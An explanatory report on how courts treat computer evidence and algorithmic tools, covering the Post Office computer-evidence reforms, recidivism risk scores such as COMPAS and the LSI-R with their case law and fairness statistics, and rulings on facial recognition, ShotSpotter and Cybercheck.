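Baroness Chakrabarti's first proposal, in February 2026, would have brought back section 69. She wanted prosecutors to offer a "reasonable demonstration" that the hardware and software they relied on were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament. After Levitt objected that this was too broad, Chakrabarti proposed a different text on March 10. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied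 that it was reliable. This deals with most of the worry about text messages, since the parties would seldom dispute them. It leaves open how much a defendant must know to raise a reasonable challenge, and a defendant without the logs may know only that the figure is wrong.

Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House what Levitt had written to him about other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols first, and India has a strict statutory process of authentication. According to Parallel Parliament, he observed that these countries' criminal courts had not ground to a halt. The comparison is some evidence against the prediction of a standstill, but one-line descriptions do not show how strictly judges apply these rules to everyday printouts.

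Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment because Levitt preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the subject on May 1. Its minutes, *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026), note the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. Members approved draft amendments, with adjustments, and left ministers to consult the peers who had spoken in the debate.

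The draft is modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) described it on the agenda as encouraging compliance with existing conditions, which the minutes identify as sections 117 and 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records. Section 129 applies when a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, and it requires proof that the information was accurate. For a branch account, a prosecutor might have to show that the clerk typed in the right amounts. At Dalmellington, the amount was right but the software recorded it four times. Section 129 expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated, so a rule based on it would probably do little about such a fault.

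Procedure rules may also be the wrong way to require anything stronger. At its next meeting, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine the admissibility of expert evidence, which is a matter for the common law (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). The presumption about computers is also common law, and abolishing it would presumably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

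The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), became law on June 29, and most took effect on October 5. They do not change the part of the rules on hearsay, where the computer-evidence draft belongs.

Meanwhile, the Post Office was contesting an appeal over Capture, the accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Capture ran on individual computers from floppy disks, and Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the program was faulty and the disks corrupted. When he first raised the Capture cases, the Post Office said it had no information on the system, so campaigners and former users pieced together how it had worked. The first subpostmaster in a Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal had already died, and her husband was waiting for the hearing.

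## Risk scores and follow-up studies of their accuracy

A risk score is a forecast, so nobody can check it on the day a judge reads it, whereas the Post Office could have checked a disputed shortfall against the branch's transaction log. Researchers have to follow many scored people, often for two years or more, and count how many the police arrest again. Rule 1101 and its state counterparts exempt bail and sentencing hearings from most of the evidence rules, so a judge at those hearings can use a score before anyone has done such a study locally.

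### How developers build and check a score

Developers start with records of people whose later conduct they know. They choose traits recorded at the outset, such as age and past arrests, and an outcome to predict, such as a new arrest within two years. A statistical program then finds the weights that best separate the people who reoffended from those who did not. One common method, logistic regression, uses this formula:

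log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of reoffending, each x is a trait and each b is a weight. Suppose a hypothetical tool sets the right-hand side to −1 + 0.3 × (past arrests) − 0.05 × (age − 20). A 25-year-old with four arrests gets −0.05, which corresponds to a probability of 49%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets −1.05, a probability of 26%.

The program sets a risk tool's weights to fit the original records, so the tool is usually more accurate on those records than on new people. A fair test uses people whose records were not used to build the tool, ideally from the place where courts will rely on it.

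Most follow-up studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counting as half. If three reoffenders scored 8, 6 and 3 and three non-reoffenders scored 7, 4 and 2, the reoffender has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

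AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. If a tool doubled every probability it reported, turning 10% into 20% and 40% into 80%, its AUC would not change. Calibration measures whether the probabilities match outcomes. In a well-calibrated tool, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. Good calibration is not enough on its own either, because a tool that gave everyone the average rate would be well calibrated but could not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people.

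The best-known risk-scoring tool in American courts is COMPAS, from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. It draws on 137 questions and reports scores from 1 to 10. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) reports that the company has published which factors enter each scale but keeps their weights secret. The scale for violent reoffending uses a person's history of violence and of breaking supervision rules, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. A score of 8 places someone in the eighth decile of a comparison group, which does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

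### Indiana separates the length of a sentence from its form

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The probation department had scored him 41, in the high-risk category, on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R). The LSI-R is a survey that covers topics such as criminal record, work, family and attitudes. The trial judge mentioned the score and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

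In *Malenchik v. State* (2010), the defendant argued before the Indiana Supreme Court that the LSI-R, a risk assessment tool, was not reliable enough for Indiana's version of Rule 702. Justice Dickson wrote that the rule does not apply at sentencing. Due process still applies, but he found that published research showed the tool to be reliable enough. He cited one Pennsylvania study as contrary authority but did not discuss it.

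Dickson did limit how a judge may use a score. A judge may use it to help decide how a person serves a sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment to order, but may not treat it as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to set the overall length. He relied partly on the LSI-R's manual, in which its developers wrote that it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty". The limit applies to low scores as well as high ones. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *J.S. v. State* (2010) reports that on the same day the court cited *Malenchik* in response to a man convicted of child molesting who wanted his fairly low LSI-R score to count in his favour.

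The distinction is less firm than it sounds. If a judge suspends two years of a six-year term because of a low risk score, the term is still six years on paper, but the defendant spends two fewer years in prison.

### Loomis and the secret weights

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk on all three scales: misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It also warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether someone went to prison or for how long. The judge told Loomis that he was a high risk according to COMPAS and listed the risk tools among the reasons for refusing probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison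 followed by five under supervision.

Loomis argued that using the scores denied him due process in three ways:

- He could not check their accuracy, because Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret.
- They described a group, while he had a right to an individual sentence.
- They took his sex into account.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three objections, and no justice dissented. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley answered the objection about secrecy by writing that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as his twelve past arrests, so he could correct the answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. She held that a score based on group data was acceptable as one factor among several. She also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex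 would misclassify both. Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the Daubert test. Bradley rejected this argument in a footnote, for the same reason Dickson had given. She cited studies on both sides but said the court could not judge their scientific reliability.

In place of a reliability test, she required a written warning in every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores. It must list the limits on their use and tell the judge that:

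- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk person;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a cross-validation study for Wisconsin, and users must keep checking and adjusting the tool as populations change;
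- its developer built it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

A judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Loomis's judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and that was enough for the court to uphold it.

The warnings are accurate, but they include no AUC, calibration figures or false-positive rate, so a judge can't tell from them how cautious to be. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court itself did not understand COMPAS. The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, then repeatedly asked both lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. Her own opinion illustrates the problem, because she mistakenly described a New York study as finding "71% accuracy". The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services' *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* reports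 an AUC of 0.71, which means that when a reoffender was paired with a non-reoffender, the tool ranked the reoffender as higher risk 71% of the time. The share of individual predictions that came true could be quite different.

Wisconsin had already begun adjusting the comparison group for COMPAS scores. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), a memo issued six months before the ruling, called norming on a comparable population an important step. An earlier draft, the department's *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, used 17,593 assessments from one division and 3,546 from another. Norming can change a person's risk label. Someone whose answers outscore 75% of a national sample gets an 8, usually labeled "high". If the same answers outscore only 55% of Wisconsin's sample, that person gets a 6, usually labeled "medium". But norming does not check who reoffended,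 so it could not replace the missing validation study. The state had a poor record on such studies. It had last validated its previous risk tool in 1984 when it commissioned a retest, carried out in 2009 and reported in the CSG Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*.

It is hard to tell how much risk scores affect sentences. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a thesis based on Wisconsin corrections data and interviews, found that sentence lengths may not follow COMPAS risk levels, which suggests that judges often depart from them. This is somewhat reassuring for defendants in general, but it can't show whether a score changed the sentence in a particular case.

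### Seeing and correcting the answers

A wrong input can affect a risk score more than a badly chosen weight. If a clerk records seven past arrests instead of four for the 25-year-old in the invented example, the probability rises from 49% to 70%. Someone who can see the entry can use a court record to correct it.

Many answers are harder to check. The person who fills in the LSI-R must judge the subject's attitudes, friendships and use of free time, and often choose between ratings such as "some room for improvement" and "need for improvement", so two officers may rate the same person differently. A 2007 review for California's prison department, which Bradley cited in *Loomis*, found no sound evidence that different evaluators rated COMPAS consistently. The department's 2010 study concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although its violence scale fell below an AUC of 0.70, the usual standard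 for predictive accuracy.

Malenchik had complained that defence lawyers did not receive the LSI-R scoring sheets before sentencing. Dickson thought it sufficient that they saw the results and could present contrary evidence. The Kansas Court of Appeals took the opposite view in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017). Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due to receive probation. He scored as high-risk on the LSI-R, which allowed the judge to put him under the stricter of two kinds of supervision. His lawyer pointed out that he had no record of violence and no drink or drug problem, and asked for the completed form, but received only the cover page, with totals for broad topics.

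The appeals court vacated the sentence. A Kansas statute entitled the defence to the presentence report, which included the assessment. The judges also found a breach of due process, because Walls could not challenge information that the trial judge had to rely on. They ordered disclosure of the questions, the answers and the points for each one. Their order excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested.

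*Walls* is unpublished, so it has limited force as precedent, but its reasoning is stronger than *Malenchik*'s on this point. A defendant who sees only a total cannot tell which answer to dispute. Kansas law also made the score a condition of the stricter supervision, whereas the Wisconsin and Indiana courts treated it as one factor among many. Even under the Kansas order, if the weights are secret, a defendant can prove that an answer is wrong but not how much the mistake raised the score, unless someone reruns the tool with the right answer.

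### The Broward County dispute

Two months before *Loomis*, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* brought COMPAS's errors to public attention. The journalists obtained scores for people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for later arrests. Their companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, gave two-year results for about 7,200 people. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

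| Two-year outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised false positives, reporting that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe's researchers replied within weeks that this was the wrong comparison, because a judge sees the score without knowing the outcome and so needs to know how often people with a given score reoffend. On that measure the two groups were close, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and the AUC was about 0.7 for both.

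The figures had a flaw that affected Northpointe's argument more than ProPublica's. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for a full two years but kept reoffenders whom it could not follow for that long. This inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The false-positive rate hardly changed, because it is calculated only among non-reoffenders, but the rates in the bottom row of the table, on which Northpointe relied, were too high.

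Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the same data in 2018 to test whether COMPAS was more accurate than untrained people. They gave online recruits short descriptions of 1,000 Broward defendants, with age, sex, current charge and past record but not race. The majority vote of about twenty recruits was right for 67% of defendants, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula using only age and number of past convictions matched COMPAS on the full data. The recruits also had a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants (37%) than for white defendants (27%), although they did not know anyone's race.

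Recruits in that study learned after each guess whether they had been right, which sentencing judges do not. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that without this feedback, people did worse than the algorithms. The result for the simple formula is more damaging to COMPAS, because a court has little reason to accept secret weights if a two-factor formula that anyone can check predicts about as well. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of past arrests predicted as well as the full tool.

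### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right, because a tool cannot normally satisfy both of their standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a tool sorts people into "high", where 60% reoffend, and "low", where 20% do, and that these rates hold in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
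| Scored high | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Scored low | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders scored high | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

In both groups, 60% of people labeled high risk and 20% of people labeled low risk reoffend. Yet a non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be labeled high risk as one in group B. This disparity follows from the arithmetic, because at those rates the tool has to label 750 of group A's 1,000 people high risk to account for its 500 reoffenders.

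In general, if r is a group's reoffending rate, PPV the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders with a low score, then:

false-positive rate = r / (1 − r) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.667 × 0.9 = 60%. If two groups have the same PPV but different values of r, they can have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate only if every high scorer reoffends or no reoffender gets a high score. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in response to the Broward dispute, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels.

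A developer could equalise the false-positive rates by moving people in group A from "high" to "low" risk. Lowering that group's rate to 14% would mean moving about 570 people, some 340 of whom would reoffend. People scored "low" would then have a 48% chance of reoffending in group A and a 20% chance in group B. Choosing between these arrangements means deciding who should bear the errors, and more data will not settle that.

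The conflict also depends on the outcome being measured correctly. Police records show arrests, not offences. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more past arrests and more new ones. A tool could then predict their arrests accurately while overstating how often they commit crimes.

### A jail study from 2026

Staff at the main jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, use COMPAS to decide how securely to house people. Severson's January 2026 draft report covers 40,170 bookings of 18,916 people between April 2021 and December 2024. It measures whether staff recorded any rule-breaking, from violence to dress-code breaches, so the results apply to conduct in jail, not reoffending.

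| COMPAS level | Bookings | With an infraction | Average stay | Infractions per 1,000 people per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16,356 | 9.9% | 22 days | 235 |
| Medium | 21,902 | 16.6% | 39 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 1,912 | 26.6% | 63 days | 276 |

The share of people who broke a rule was 2.7 times as high among those rated maximum as among those rated minimum, but the maximum group also stayed almost three times as long. Their infraction rate per day in jail was only 17% higher. The tool separated people somewhat better on first infractions. By day 90, an estimated 49% of the maximum group and 33% of the minimum group would have had one.

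The AUC was 0.585. Severson notes that using three broad levels instead of the underlying scores probably lowers this figure. Equivant rates anything from 0.55 to 0.63 as "fair", while other researchers reserve "good" for values above 0.70, so a court learns very little from the adjective alone.

Overall accuracy can mislead even more. Predicting an infraction for everyone rated maximum, and for nobody else, was right in 83.4% of bookings. Predicting no infractions at all would have been right in 85.6%.

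### Canada requires the research

Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, had spent more than thirty years in Canadian federal prisons for murder and attempted murder. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Their developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. The scores had affected his security level, his requests for escorted leave and the service's advice on parole.

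The psychologist Stephen Hart, an expert witness, testified that the five tools were more likely than not to work differently for Indigenous people. He could not say whether the difference was trivial or serious, because nobody had done the research. The prison service had known of the concern since 2000. It had tested some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had not studied these five.

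In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Justice Wagner held for a seven-judge majority that the Correctional Service of Canada had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. Ewert did not have to prove that his risk scores were wrong, only that the service had good reason to doubt them, could feasibly have checked them and did nothing. To keep using the risk-assessment tools, the service had to study whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. The two other judges thought the statute required only accurate records of the scores.

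The lack of validation studies won Ewert his statutory claim but defeated his constitutional ones, because without studies he could not show that the tools overstated Indigenous prisoners' risk or were unrelated to public safety. The result therefore rests on one Canadian statute and would not carry over to a defendant in Wisconsin. It still deals with a missing validation study better than the *Loomis* warnings do, because it puts the work of checking the tool on the institution that chose it and holds the records.

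Later research had mixed results. In *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals*, Lee, Hanson and Blais tested the ranking and calibration of two related tools, Static-99R and Static-2002R, on 1,560 white people and 653 people of Indigenous heritage with a history of sexual crimes. Summarizing the study, Public Safety Canada concluded that the evidence now justified using Static-99R to predict sexual reoffending by Indigenous people, but not Static-2002R. This difference between two tools with nearly the same name and purpose is a good reason not to treat one tool's validation as evidence for another. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) extends this research to two tools used with men in Quebec's correctional system, and examines whether individual questions work differently for Indigenous and non-Indigenous men.

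### Civil commitment, where the reliability tests apply

About twenty American states can confine a person after a prison sentence ends if a court finds that a mental condition makes further sexual crimes likely. These civil commitment trials follow the rules of evidence, so an expert's risk tool has to pass the Frye or Daubert test. In the Kansas case *In re Care & Treatment of Barnett*, a psychologist used Static-99R to support her view that Barnett was at high risk of committing sexually violent offences.

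Courts have generally admitted such tools. New Jersey's highest court allowed them in *In re Commitment of R.S.* (2002), where the State's experts used scores as one part of their opinions. In *In re Commitment of Simons* (2004), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the Frye test applied and that the tools met it, because professionals who assess sex offenders generally accept them. A similarly narrow choice of field later helped TrueAllele in *Anderson*. Once a tool is generally accepted, challenges to its modest accuracy are left to cross-examination.

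Either side can invoke the reliability rules. In the Kansas Court of Appeals' *In re Care & Treatment of Garcia* (2018), the State objected to testimony about two projective tests that Garcia's expert had used. Such tests typically ask a person to interpret ambiguous images or prompts. The State lost the appeal, so the finding that it had not proved Garcia a sexually violent predator stood.

A person facing commitment can demand a hearing on a tool's error rate, but a defendant facing ten years in prison cannot do so under the evidence rules. Dickson reasoned in *Malenchik* that a sentencing judge needs the widest range of relevant information. That reasoning supports giving the judge the tool's error rates as much as it supports giving the judge the score.

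### Outcomes that detention hides

A follow-up study can count new arrests only among people who were released. Suppose 200 defendants score high, a judge detains 150 before trial, and 15 of the 50 who go free are rearrested. The observed rate is 30%. If none of the other 150 would have been rearrested, the true rate for high scorers is 15 in 200, or 7.5%. If all of them would have been, it is 165 in 200, or 82.5%. The people released probably had something in their favour, such as a steady job, so their rate may well understate the group's. Researchers can narrow the range by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, but they cannot observe what a detained person would have done if released.

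A defendant wrongly rated high risk and then detained can't show that the rating was wrong by staying out of trouble while free. Prison delays that test and may change its result, since people come out older and in different circumstances. Using a score can also change the outcome it predicts. In Bernalillo County, the COMPAS rating helps decide where someone is housed in the jail, and closer supervision there could prevent infractions or reveal more of them.

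Even a perfectly measured reoffending rate describes a group. If 60% of high scorers reoffend, 40% do not, and the score cannot be used to tell them apart. Loomis's expert compared COMPAS to car insurance, where insurers can set a sensible premium for young drivers without knowing which of them will crash. The comparison is fair, but a judge who relies on experience also generalises from earlier defendants, without a record of how often those guesses were right. Severson cites 2025 research by Viljoen and colleagues for the view that structured tools are, on balance, more accurate and less biased than unaided professional judgment.

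A person can add information that the questionnaire leaves out. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a computed risk level in about 10% of cases. Jail staff in Bernalillo County overrode COMPAS in about 4.8% of cases, choosing from fourteen approved reasons. Severson left those cases out of the main analysis because the final placement no longer reflected the tool's recommendation. A jail that kept the original score, the override and the reason for it could later find out whether its staff had improved on the tool.

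## Court rulings on newer AI outputs

Police usually use a facial recognition match as a lead rather than as trial evidence. Like a risk score, the match can affect a case without passing any test of reliability. Most rulings on the technology therefore concern what prosecutors must disclose about a search, or whether a match can support a warrant or an arrest. Courts have ruled less often on gunshot sensors, AI-enhanced video and text from language models, and several of those rulings are trial court orders that don't bind other judges.

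### From a camera still to a list of names

An analyst starts with a picture of the unknown person, called the probe, which is often a still from a surveillance camera. The analyst may crop it, correct the lighting or change the facial expression. The software reduces the face to a set of measurements, compares them with the photos in a database and returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a similarity score. Someone then decides which candidate, if any, to send to the detectives.

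A facial recognition score measures how similar two photos are, not the probability that they show the same person. Fasciale (2026), in *State v. Tybear Miles*, summarised a brief on this from Michael King, a biometrics expert. Scores depend on each system's algorithm, and police may set a low threshold so that a search always returns a full list of candidates. Such a search can return ten names even if the culprit's photo is not in the database. A stricter threshold may not solve the problem when the database is large. If one in 100,000 comparisons between different people passes it, a search of a million photos will return about ten wrong candidates.

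### Arteaga and the search records

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and took $8,950. Detectives sent a still to a state intelligence centre, where an investigator found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives instead sent all their footage to the New York Police Department (NYPD), where an analyst chose a still, ran a search and named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". When detectives showed six photos to the employee and to the shop's manager, who had not been present at the robbery, both picked Arteaga's.

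Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search. Prosecutors gave them the NYPD's report, which included the stills, the first ten candidates for each still with their scores, and some handwritten notes. Many stills had two candidate lists, which suggests the analyst searched two databases or used two programs. The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the rest, because the NYPD held it and the prosecutors planned to rely on the two witnesses, not on the software.

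Three judges of the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), a published opinion. They reasoned that if the software had picked the wrong man, the witnesses had no chance of choosing the right one, and that the software's other candidates might include the real robber. The NYPD had run the search at New Jersey's request, so the judges treated the department as part of the prosecution team and rejected the State's argument that Arteaga should subpoena the records himself. They relied on a detailed statement from a defence expert and noted that no New Jersey court had found the technology reliable.

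The judges still allowed the two identifications, because the test is whether the police ran the procedure fairly, regardless of why they showed a witness someone's photo. This part of the ruling is less convincing. The software looks for the face most like the robber's, so an innocent candidate will often be a lookalike, and a witness who picks that person adds little independent support for the match. Defence lawyers can explain this to a jury, but they need the search records to do it well.

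Arteaga never received the details. According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because the search had taken place in another state, an argument they had not made on appeal. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office said prosecutors in other cases were also telling defendants to subpoena the material themselves, the answer the appeals court had rejected.

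### Miles replaces the checklist

New Jersey's highest court addressed the subject in a Jersey City murder case. An informant had watched street-camera footage recorded minutes before the shooting, recognised a man he knew as "Fat Daddy" and gave police an Instagram username. An officer ran the profile picture through a regional facial recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. No witness identified Miles as the gunman.

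The trial judge ordered prosecutors to produce the same thirteen items as in *Arteaga*. They handed over four pages, apparently from two searches, and sought to appeal. Miles ranked eighth of ten candidates in one search, and five different photos of him filled the first five places in the other. The state police had no record of any request in the case, so it was unclear who had run the searches. In a short order, the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) declined to hear the appeal, reasoning that *Arteaga* applied because police had used the technology.

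On June 24, 2026, Fasciale held for a unanimous court that no fixed checklist applies. The State must identify the tools it used and explain how it used them, and he wrote that this will be the minimum in most cases. To get proprietary material, a defendant must show a particularised need, the test from *Pickett*, the earlier New Jersey case on TrueAllele's source code. The thirteen items fare roughly as follows:

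| Item requested in *Arteaga* | Position in *Miles* |
|---|---|
| Program's name, maker and version | Disclose |
| Source code | Only after a particularised need |
| Facial features measured and their weights | Not specifically addressed; same test if proprietary |
| Error rates and how someone calculated them | Disclose key performance measures, including public documents on error rates |
| Results in NIST's tests of face recognition programs | Disclose |
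| Original and edited versions of the probe | Disclose |
| Matched photo, candidate list and scores | State had already supplied part |
| Meaning of the scores | Disclose |
| Database's size, sources and upkeep | Disclose information about the database; details not specified |
| Analyst's report, notes and training | Disclose |

The State had argued that the search was irrelevant because the informant's tip alone would have led to Miles. Fasciale answered that the records could help the defence challenge the investigation and the people who had identified Miles in videos, and might point to someone else. The two candidate lists support Fasciale, because a jury told only of a "positive match" would not know that seven photos had ranked above Miles's in one search.

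Putting the source code in a separate category makes sense for face matching, because most of what a modern program does depends on numbers it learned in training. The defence would probably learn more from testing the program on known faces than from reading its code. Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know whether the code would help.

The court left it to the trial judge to decide what happens if the State cannot produce the required records. That decision could matter more than the list of records. Prosecutors do not plan to offer the match at trial, so excluding it would not hurt their case. A meaningful penalty would have to apply to evidence that came from the match, such as the later identifications.

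### Warrants and arrests based on a match

In February 2024, street cameras in Cleveland recorded one man shooting another and then going back towards an apartment building. Six days later, detectives saw a man with similar clothes, build, hair and walk go from that area to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's cameras to a regional intelligence centre that uses Clearview AI, a commercial facial recognition service. The resulting report named Qeyeon Tolbert. It carried a disclaimer that the results were only leads, that investigators had to verify them independently and that nobody should use them in a court filing.

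The detective's search warrant application said that police had "received an identification" from the centre, but did not mention the software or the disclaimer. Officers searched Tolbert's apartment and found a gun and a black Adidas tracksuit. The trial judge suppressed this evidence, comparing the centre to an anonymous informant.

An Ohio appeals court reversed in *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025). A defendant who challenges a warrant as based on a false statement must show that the officer made the statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the rest of the application would not have justified the search. The trial judge had made no findings on either point, so the appeals court sent the case back. No court had examined Clearview's accuracy, because prosecutors said they would not offer the match at trial, so the judge held no Daubert hearing.

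By April 2026 the case was on appeal again. In *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief for civil liberties and defence groups, Kessler, Gilbert and Levenson (2026) argued that the detective had concealed a search that returned "multiple photos of multiple people". The omission looks serious, since the judge who signed the warrant could not have known how weak the "identification" might be. But in Tolbert's case, unlike Arteaga's, detectives had already connected the man in the shop with the shooting. They needed the software mainly for his name and, through it, his parole address.

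A federal judge in Kentucky went further in November 2026, in a civil suit over an arrest for cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Alain Vizcay Osorio showed he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He refused to dismiss the suit or to give the detective immunity at that stage. A judge assumes the complaint is true at this point, so Meredith has not found that the detective relied on the face recognition match alone, which the complaint says the police department's own policy forbade.

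Prosecutors can also lose a case over how they handle records. In *People v. Zuhdi A.* (2025), a New York City trial judge dismissed charges under the state's speedy-trial law. internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* reports that the judge cited unauthorised facial recognition, improper access to driver records and a failure to pursue and disclose fire department and police records. The judge ruled on the government's diligence and did not decide whether the facial recognition match was accurate.

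Many disputes over facial recognition end without a ruling. Phoenix prosecutors dropped a murder charge against Javier Lorenzano-Nunez in August 2025, ten months after an arrest that his lawyers blamed on facial recognition. Prosecutors would not say whether they thought police had the wrong man, according to ABC15's *Police used facial recognition to make a big cold case bust*. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. The rulings and known wrongful arrests cannot show how often searches go wrong, because many defendants plead guilty and some never learn that police ran a search.

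### Gunshot sensors and analysts' changes

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that alerts police to gunfire. It locates a sound by comparing the times at which different sensors pick it up. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if one sensor picks up a bang a tenth of a second before another, the source was about 34 metres closer to the first. Software also classifies the sound, and a human reviewer can overrule that classification. Proof that the system locates sounds well does not show that it can distinguish a gunshot from a firework.

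Appeals courts have disagreed about how much scrutiny ShotSpotter evidence needs. In *State v. Hill* (2014), Nebraska's highest court upheld a trial judge's decision to admit it under Daubert. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting it, to decide whether scientists generally accepted the system as proof that someone had fired a gun.

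The best-known dispute over an analyst's changes ended without a Frye hearing. Chicago prosecutors charged Michael Williams with shooting a passenger in his car in 2020. ShotSpotter's software first classified the sound as a firework, and a reviewer changed the label to a gunshot. The address in the company's records later changed to one nearer to where prosecutors said the shooting happened. The company denied altering evidence to suit the police and said the coordinates had been in the same area from the start. When the defence asked for a Frye hearing, prosecutors withdrew the ShotSpotter evidence. They dropped the case in 2021, after Williams had spent almost a year in jail.

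People may recognise some sounds better than the software does, so a reviewer's correction is not suspicious in itself. But a court needs the original classification, the recording, the time of each change and the reason for it. A reviewer who changes a result within a minute, before hearing anything about a suspect, gives much better evidence than one who changes it months later at a detective's request.

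### Cybercheck's missing data

Cybercheck raised a more basic problem because outsiders could not tell how it reached its answers. The Canadian company Global Intelligence sold it to police as a tool that used publicly available internet data to place a suspect's "cyber profile" near a crime scene. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified in criminal cases that Cybercheck was more than 90% accurate, but no independent study supported that figure.

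Prosecutors in Akron, Ohio, had Cybercheck reports on Phillip Mendoza, who was charged with a double murder. According to press accounts, one version placed his profile near the scene more than two weeks after the killings, and a second was the same except that it gave the right date. Defence lawyers asked for the software and the data behind its findings. Mosher said the system did not keep the underlying data, and prosecutors withdrew the reports.

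That withdrawal set no precedent on Cybercheck's accuracy, but the missing data made a fair test almost impossible. If a report claims that a phone contacted a wireless router at 9:23 p.m., a defence expert could look for the router's records or ask whether outsiders could have obtained such data. Without the underlying entry, the expert has only the report's conclusion and a percentage. Even a real accuracy rate of 90% would be hard to use unless the expert knew what counted as a correct answer and which cases the company had tested.

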